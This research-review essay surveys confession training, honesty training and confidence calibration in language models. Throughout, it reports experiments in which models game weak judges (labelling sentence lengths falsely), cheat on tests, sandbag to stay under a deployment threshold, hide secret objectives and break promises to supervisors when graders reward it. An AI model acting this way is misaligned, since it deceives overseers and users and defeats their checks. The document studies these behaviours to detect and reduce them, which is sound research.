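OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a developer message prompts it to write a report that lists everything the answer should have done, analyzes whether the answer did each of those things, and lists uncertainties and judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report on how complete and accurate it is. This score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

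SEE rewarded the model for predicting a judge's grade. Here the judge checks the model's account of what it did, and does not need to know in advance whether the model complied. OpenAI points out that a developer who already knew about a failure could simply penalize it.

Even when the report and the answer are rewarded separately, training one can affect the other because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that is switched off while the main model answers.

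### Why admitting a failure can pay more than hiding it

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a model should learn to admit its failures. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick that games them has a 50% chance. A model rewarded for passing the tests learns the trick. A judge then evaluates the model's report of what it did, and might accept a false denial 50% of the time. If the model admits the trick, it can show exactly how it gamed the tests, and the judge only has to check that. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it, even though the judge is easy to fool. Barak and colleagues expect the argument to apply best to flagrant, deliberate cheating, because the model can easily provide evidence of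 it.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar comparison on small models. In one task, the model decides whether a Python function is correct. It earns b points for answering "correct", which the reward never checks, and r points for answering "buggy" with an input on which the function fails. If the model finds such an input for a buggy function with probability p, it earns pr points on average by looking for the bug and b points by falsely answering "correct". The model should stay honest when pr is greater than b. One code model had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If both rewards were 1 point, it would earn 0.735 points on average by looking for the bug and 1 point by bluffing, so the reward for a proven bug would have to be at least 1.36 times as large.

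The rule predicted the results well. Across seven conditions, mostly code and logic puzzles, no run with pr above b ended with the model bluffing on most items. When pr was below b, models generally learned to bluff, although some recovered because practice made them better at finding the evidence. When admissions were rewarded too heavily, with pr at three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

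These results tie honesty to how well a model can prove its own failures, which is harder on open-ended tasks. A model can prove that it gamed a test by pointing to a line of code, but it has no comparable proof that an essay's central argument is weak. Suppose a judge would notice the weakness without help 2% of the time, and would reject an accurate admission of it 10% of the time. Saying nothing would then succeed 98% of the time and admitting the weakness 90%, so the reward would favour silence. In response to such objections, the OpenAI researchers have said they are exploring a judge with more computing power than the model it checks, and a heavy penalty for failing to report tampering or judgement calls.

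### The letter with counted sentences

To test their argument, the OpenAI researchers trained a model against a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length.

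As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failures in the answers. The confessions became more accurate under the same judge, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the word counts.

The researchers did not repeat the training without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, expects the confessions would have been significantly less accurate without it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, weakly expects they would have improved anyway. He bases this on unpublished experiments in which his team tested how well a model could recognize cheating after it had learned to cheat on code.

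Writing a letter is an open-ended task, but the failure here was a wrong word count, which anyone can check. The model's confession also quoted phrases from the letter as evidence that the letter described the sport and the chef's first impression of it. Quotations are enough to check whether the letter covers those topics, but not whether it is funny or sounds like a chef.

### Results on unfamiliar tests

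OpenAI tested its confession-trained model on tasks that were unlike its training and tended to provoke cheating, scheming, broken instructions or invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of failures that went unreported must be higher. That share would be 11% if the model had failed in 40% of cases, and 44% if it had failed in 10%.

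Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely claimed otherwise even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that this had caused it to fail a requirement, and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

Confessions got worse on one test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model learns during the test that its developer will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay under the limit. The OpenAI researchers agree that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why.

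Almost all of the failures that the model did not report happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

### Did the model become more honest?

Marks doubts that the better confessions came from greater honesty. He first suggested that the model might have learned what the training judge counted as a good confession. Barak and Wu answered that the tests used a different judge, which looked for the specific misbehaviour in each test. Marks withdrew the suggestion and guessed instead that training had made the model more thorough. The errors support this guess. The OpenAI researchers found no deliberate omissions in the model's confessions before or after training, so on these tests there was no lying for the training to remove.

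Wu accepted that Marks might be right but thought honesty might also have improved. He noted that the training judge seemed to rate longer confessions higher, and that on some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it had not done. Both observations are consistent with the model simply listing more problems. He also argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest.

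A user who wants to know what went wrong benefits either way, but the difference matters for transfer. Thoroughness helps only where a closer look reveals the mistake. A model can catch an overlong sentence by rereading a letter, but if it finds its own bad argument convincing, it may still find it convincing after rereading.

Marks's view also draws on a study by his group, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Training models to report their own deception raised their honesty from 27% to 52%, averaged over five settings that differed from the training. In three settings, the researchers had first trained the models to lie about particular facts, and the honesty training did not cover those facts. The group also tried to create an output channel that received only honesty training, like OpenAI's confessions. The models told the same lies in that channel as elsewhere, and using it worked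 no better than training them to be honest in ordinary replies.

Marks concludes that honesty training generalizes only if the model would otherwise have lied on the training examples. Li, Phuong and Tan tested this more directly in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They tested it on tasks of 20 to 150 turns with a secret instruction, such as to book flights only with one expensive airline. The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model admitted having one almost every time, made false admissions at most 1% of the time, and revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

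The effect mostly disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit errors they had written into the conversation for it. After this training, it revealed none of the details on any task. GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors about 99% of the time, so the training had almost nothing to correct. If Marks is right, confession training on ordinary tasks should do little for honesty, because GPT-5 Thinking confessed honestly before that training.

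Part of the original effect may have occurred because training made the model less obedient, and keeping the objective secret was itself an instruction. When a system instruction conflicted with the user's, GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main reason.

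### Willing to admit a failure, but unaware of it

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, which is whether a model says what it believes, from accuracy, which is whether those beliefs are correct. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same distinction in training. They chose very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call that answer false and the correct answer true, most of the generalization to hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to defend its wrong answer and reject the correct one, much of the generalization returned. The model had learned to report its beliefs, whether or not they were true. In the secret-instruction tests, the model's belief about its objective was clear because the objective was written in its prompt.

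A model can also represent the truth internally but not report it. Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff on the simpler logic puzzles, but a probe trained before reinforcement learning could still identify the true verdict from their internal representations. Honesty training can help with this kind of failure.

Researchers often find it hard to establish what a model believes. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. The same doubt could apply to the three Anthropic settings that used such models. In some of the cases Anthropic tested, models fine-tuned to detect lies barely beat models that were only prompted to do so, and larger prompted models often beat them.

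The share of its failures that a model reports is roughly the chance that it notices a failure multiplied by the chance that it admits a failure it has noticed. Suppose a model notices 95% of its word-count errors but only 20% of the weak arguments in its essays. If honesty training raises the chance that it admits a noticed failure from 50% to 100%, the share of word-count errors it reports will rise from about 48% to 95%, but the share of weak arguments will rise only from 10% to 20%. So even if willingness to admit failures transfers perfectly from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, the model might still leave most of its failures on open-ended tasks unreported.

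A model drafting a grant application for a charity could honestly report that the draft is over the page limit or that it made up a budget figure. The application might also fail because the funder has lost interest in school sports, or because the story about one grateful pupil sounds invented. Even a perfectly honest model would not report these problems if it had not noticed them. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a model may confess honestly to problems researchers ask about but not to those they did not think to ask about.

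The confession includes a list of uncertainties, where the model can state its doubts. But if the model lists ten, the charity can't tell which one is most likely to lose it the grant. To work that out, the model would have to judge how likely each problem is, which is the skill that calibration training tries to improve.

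## Why calibration may fail to carry over, checked against the cases

Calibration training on tasks with an answer key has usually improved a model's confidence estimates on other kinds of question too, but by less, and in a few cases not at all. Some of the explanations researchers have proposed for this shortfall predict errors in the level of confidence, which raise expected calibration error (ECE), and others predict errors in ranking, which lower AUROC. The earlier experiments can therefore help distinguish between these explanations.

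### A different success rate

A model may learn an average confidence that suits its training tasks and keep that average on tasks where it succeeds more or less often. If its average confidence is c and it succeeds at rate b, its ECE is at least the gap between c and b, and exactly that gap if it states c on every answer. A change in success rate should therefore raise ECE, but it is no reason to expect AUROC to fall.

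The two RLCR runs by Damani and colleagues allow a rough check. After the maths run, the model got about 73% of maths questions right but only 51% of the questions in unfamiliar sets. If its average confidence had stayed at 73%, its out-of-domain ECE would have been at least 0.22, which fits the actual figure of 0.25. After the run on document questions (HotpotQA), accuracy was 62% on familiar questions and 56% on unfamiliar ones. The same reasoning gives a minimum ECE of only 0.06, but the actual out-of-domain figure was 0.21. The check is rough because it uses accuracy on familiar questions in place of average confidence, which the published results do not include.

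The document run fits much better when we look at each test set separately. Accuracy was far below 62% on some sets and far above it on others. These differences cancel out in the average accuracy but not in the average ECE. The table shows the ECE the model would have had if its stated confidence had always been 62%.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE at a constant 62% | Actual ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
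| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Average | 56% | 0.24 | 0.21 |

On five of the six sets, the constant guess is within 0.05 of the actual ECE. On SimpleQA, the model's ECE was lower than the guess, so the model must have lowered its confidence somewhat for obscure facts.

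A constant confidence of 73% fits the maths run less well on individual datasets. The run's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.34, which that confidence would produce only if the model had answered 39% of the questions correctly. The document-trained model answered 91% correctly. If the maths-trained model was similarly accurate, it must have become much less confident on questions it found easy.

Other experiments support the explanation. When Wang and colleagues reran RLCR on Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 65% on maths to 44% on general questions, and ECE rose from 0.14 to 0.31. In the experiment by Igoe and colleagues, half of the hypotheses in each field were true, and calibration carried over to a new field.

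On open-ended tasks, the success rate also depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used three judge models that differed in strictness, so the same answers could have a high success rate under one judge and a low rate under another. The model would not learn from practice on maths which success rate to expect.

### Confidence that moves less than accuracy

A change in success rate does not harm calibration if the model's confidence changes with it. Moore and colleagues tested this with LifeEval, a task that varies only the difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. With a margin of one year, the 11 models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

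From the hardest version to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have observed this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. This makes confidence too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, even if the forecaster has no general tendency to be overconfident.

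The size of the effect differed greatly between models, so it is not inevitable. Moore and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty perfectly and 1 means that it does not change with difficulty. Five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 1.00, with an average confidence of 80%. The two groups guessed about equally well, so knowledge of life expectancy alone does not explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated.

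LifeEval may make calibration unusually easy, because the question states the margin and so shows how hard the task is. The life tables may also have been in the models' training text. Someone who asks for a eulogy gives no comparable clue about how hard the family will be to please.

Wang and colleagues trace the weak response to the confidences that a model gives before calibration training, which are nearly all high. They prove a lower limit on the resulting error. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model never states a number within δ of p, its expected Brier score is at least

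p(1 − p) + δ².

For example, if the true chance is 20% and the model never states less than 70%, the score is at least 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a model that stated 20%.

Their remedy, a supervised stage that teaches the model to write low numbers as well as high ones, also tests the explanation. On the eight general question sets, the correlation between accuracy and average confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.73 when RLCR followed this stage. Accuracy fell by about 21 points from maths to general questions with or without the stage, but out-of-domain ECE was much lower with it. With Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, the stage lowered average ECE over six maths and general sets from 0.23 to 0.12. How badly calibration transfers therefore depends in large part on whether the model has learned to give low numbers, and not only on the change in success rate.

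### Fewer signs of error

A model can often find a mistake in a maths answer by recomputing it or running a program, but neither the model nor a reader can check an essay this way. If confidence depends on the signs of error that such checks reveal, calibration should transfer between tasks that offer similar signs, and the model should lose its ability to rank its answers where those signs are missing. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues fits this prediction, since a code tool lowered a model's confidence in its wrong answers and a search tool raised it.

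Researchers have also looked inside models to find out what stated confidence depends on. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model computes its confidence when it reads the request for it or earlier, while answering. The experiments mainly used the open model Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then chose from a list of confidence levels.

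Researchers changed the model's internal activations at the line break right after its answer, before it reached the request for confidence. When they copied in activations from an answer the model was unsure of, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the model from looking back at the question and answer when it stated its confidence had no more effect than a control. The model therefore seems to form an estimate as soon as it finishes answering and retrieve it later.

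This estimate reflects more than how likely the words were. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Without any calibration training, Gemma had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

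The answers in these experiments were a few words long, and the researchers told the model not to reason in writing. They also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes at length before it answers. Disrupting the position after its answer had little effect, because information about confidence was spread over the reasoning text. This information might also be spread across an essay, but the experiments did not include long answers.

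An estimate of fit can miss errors that sound right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five small open models questions with answers already filled in and had them write only the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the right answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The right answer got more confidence in only about a third of pairs, while the two tied in 46% and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Answers to unrelated questions got 18% on average, so the models did detect answers that made no sense.

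Confidence also depended on wording. When a trivia question had several accepted answers, the models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative. The standard form was usually closer to what the models would have written themselves.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tested a model on three kinds of wrong answer to each of 1,929 questions. The model's average confidence was 31% for plausible wrong answers, 12% for clearly wrong answers on the right topic, and 6% for answers to unrelated questions. So a model can have low confidence in a plausible mistake, but its confidence is higher when the mistake is more plausible.

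A model can also assign high confidence to several incompatible answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up Qwen3-8B's confidence in rival answers to the same trivia question. The total often exceeded 100%, even when the model had answered correctly, and the same trend appeared on SimpleQA and in biographies.

The earlier experiments support this explanation only in part. Models trained on code ranked their maths answers well, and maths offers many signs of error. But CoCal's companion network, which learned from maths, kept much of its ranking ability on factual questions, where the model has nothing to recompute. Missing signs of error would explain weaker ranking on these questions but not a complete failure. The clearest failures occur where judging the answer takes knowledge that the model lacks, such as predicting the results of experiments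 in *SciPredict*.

Advice probably has the same problem. If a model recommends a mountain path that a landslide closed last spring, the recommendation fits the question as well as one for an open path. Only someone who knows about the landslide would give it lower confidence.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a chat, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

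The models were more confident in an answer when it was attributed to them. The difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from seven verbal levels, such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. If the models were mainly trying to agree with the user, we would expect the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

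This bias exists on tasks with an answer key too, so calibration training can correct it there. The correction will carry over only if the bias is about the same size elsewhere. For stated percentages, the bias was 18 points on MMLU, 10 on school maths (GSM8K) and 8 on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A model that learned to take off 18 points would therefore state confidence about 10 points too low on TruthfulQA. That error is much smaller than most of the out-of-domain gaps in the RLCR experiments. The bias also depends on the model. On MMLU it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

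If this bias were the main obstacle, a separate network that judges the model's answers should transfer better than the model's own stated confidence, but the results are mixed. CoCal's companion was much better calibrated than RLCR on factual questions. However, Wu and colleagues' critic did worse than stated confidence on SimpleQA, and Damani and colleagues' separate classifier did slightly worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions.

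Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the bias without any training. It lowered ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. It probably can't remove the bias entirely. Kim and Kang found that models gave their own wrong answers 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers, although the prompt didn't identify who wrote them. The model may be agreeing with what it already believes. If a user pasted a model's business plan back into the chat as a colleague's work, the model might become less sure of the plan without finding the flaw in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the bias occurs in subjective tasks.

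### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained with rewards may learn to predict its grader's judgments instead of the truth. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The more the two copies differ in how they behave, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

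| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers during training. The effect was even stronger when the open model gpt-oss-120b was trained specifically to cheat on tests, which raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

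These tests concern promises and coding style, so applying them to stated confidence is an inference. On a maths problem with an answer key, the grader's verdict matches the truth, so a model that predicts the verdict would state the same confidence as one that estimates the truth. A test on other questions with a key could not distinguish the two models, but their confidence would differ on open-ended tasks. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of market reports that contain precise sales figures, but the figures are wrong in half of those reports. A model that predicts the judge's verdict would state 90% confidence, while one that estimates whether the report is accurate would state at most 50%.

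Højmark and colleagues add that this behaviour can depend on context. A model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and rely on other habits in ordinary chat. Its confidence could then be accurate on exam-like tasks but unreliable in conversation. They also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which training against bad behaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

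The calibration experiments give little evidence either way. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on one judge's scores also got better at predicting two other judges' scores, but they may have learned preferences that all three judges share. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, some models failed on purpose when doing so raised their reward, but a model can learn to do this without having any beliefs about a grader. The experiments also mostly used small models, which may be less able than o3 to work out what a grader rewards.

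### Rewards that favour a confident tone

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, this training will work against calibration, most directly in the open-ended conversations that developers use it for.

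Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of identical existing answers, adding a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. One widely available reward model rated the high-confidence version higher for 97% of the good answers and 94% of the bad ones. Training a chatbot with this model would reward it for claiming high confidence whatever it wrote.

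They tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Afterwards it chose the high score for 64% of the good answers and 38% of the bad ones. The other correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence from the response, scores the answer as r, compares r with a running average m, and uses the reward

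r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point to the reward, a confidence of 0.5 adds nothing, and zero confidence takes a point away.

This second reward is not a proper scoring rule because it is linear in s. A model maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100% whenever its answer is expected to beat the average by any margin, and 0% whenever it is expected to fall short. The reward can discourage overconfidence on bad answers, but it doesn't encourage fine distinctions in confidence.

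The results are consistent with this. The table shows averages over six datasets with answer keys, for a version of Llama 3 8B that reasoned step by step before answering.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 58% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary preference training | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Corrected reward model | 66% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Corrected reward calculation | 66% | 0.21 | 0.58 |

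Both corrections lowered ECE, but neither made the model better at ranking its answers. In these averages, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.30 with ordinary preference training, probably because the model got more answers right, although Leng and colleagues describe that training as harmful to calibration. The reward models are clearly biased, but the effect of that bias on the trained model's calibration is less clear.

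Leng and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of open-ended chat requests, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Ordinary preference training scored 8.00 on MT-Bench and 14.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.05 and 14.1 for the corrected reward model and 7.87 and 13.7 for the corrected calculation. The corrections did little or no harm to the chatbot's answers. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not whether the stated confidence is accurate. During training, the model rated its confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of its responses to a quarter of the single-turn requests, so that confidence could have been tested on chat.

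Reinforcement learning may also push a model toward certainty even when the reward doesn't favor a confident tone. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that supervised training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to whatever scored slightly better until the model is nearly certain. With Qwen3-4B, supervised training lowered ECE from 0.16 to 0.03 on seven sets of questions, while two common methods of reward and preference training made confidence less reliable. They measured confidence from the model's probabilities, not from a number it wrote. Their training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the gain doesn't show whether calibration transfers.

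RLCR shows that reinforcement learning can produce well-calibrated confidence when the reward depends on calibration. It also shows that transfer can fall short without preference training. Damani and colleagues started from a base model that had never had any, and after RLCR it was still worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Rewards for a confident tone may matter more for commercial chatbots, which go through both kinds of training. The calibration experiments did not test whether calibration trained on maths remains after preference training.

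### Signals that different tasks may share

There are also reasons to expect calibration to transfer. If a model forms one internal estimate of whether an answer is right, learning to report it accurately on maths should help on other tasks. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma formed its confidence at the same position, right after the answer, on trivia, maths and MMLU questions. They found the same in Qwen 2.5 7B. This suggests a general mechanism, but does not prove that the same internal pattern represents confidence on every kind of question.

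Researchers have tested that more directly with probes that look for a direction in the model's activations along which right and wrong answers differ. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to MMLU answers from Llama 3.1 8B. These probes generally ranked the answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which is evidence for a shared signal.

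*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA) but not to specialized domains. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a direction for each task from 50 marked answers and reports that the directions for different tasks are almost at right angles, so a score along one is almost no help in predicting position along another.

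The three results are compatible if similar tasks share the signal. MMLU consists largely of factual questions, so it is close to the factual statements the probe was trained on. Jang and colleagues found similar limits on transfer when they trained stated confidence on reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks.

Separate directions are a bigger obstacle for a probe than for a model that learns to state its confidence. A probe can read only the direction it was trained on, but a model could learn to turn several internal signals into the same kind of number. Probes can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from positions where changing the activations had no effect on what the model stated. In experiments with calibration rewards, the probes built by Damani and colleagues and by Bani-Harouni and colleagues were worse calibrated on unfamiliar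 questions than the models trained to state their confidence, which fits this view.

An internal confidence signal that works well on simple tasks may be less reliable on complex ones. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures with a simple question, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and controlled how strong the evidence was. They measured confidence as the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. For an ideal observer with noisy vision, stronger evidence should raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, because a mistake on an easy picture can only be narrow. The models showed this pattern in the simple tasks. In complex visual reasoning, the measure still helped to predict which answers were right, but the full pattern disappeared.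 Judging an argument is even less like comparing two patches, since nobody can place the evidence for it on a single scale.

A second reason to expect transfer is that models may be able to judge their answers before any calibration training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this on MMLU using the probabilities that models assign to the answer letters. Six base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, had an average ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.22 after instruction training and in the usual chat format. If calibration training mainly recovers an ability that instruction training had hidden, it need not teach that ability again for every kind of task.

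But the base models could not put this ability into words. Their average ECE was 0.39 when the researchers asked them for a percentage for each answer option. A model would still have to learn to turn its internal probabilities into a stated number, and that skill may carry over most easily. The rerun by Wang and colleagues supports this. On general questions, RLCR training on maths clearly lowered ECE but hardly raised AUROC, so the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better, but it was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The document run by Damani and colleagues points the other way, because AUROC on unfamiliar questions rose much more. However, their model had shown almost no ability to rank its answers before training, so it is unclear whether it gained the ability or only learned to show it.

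Something similar may be true of open-ended requests, because the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could predict their judge's scores to some extent before any training.
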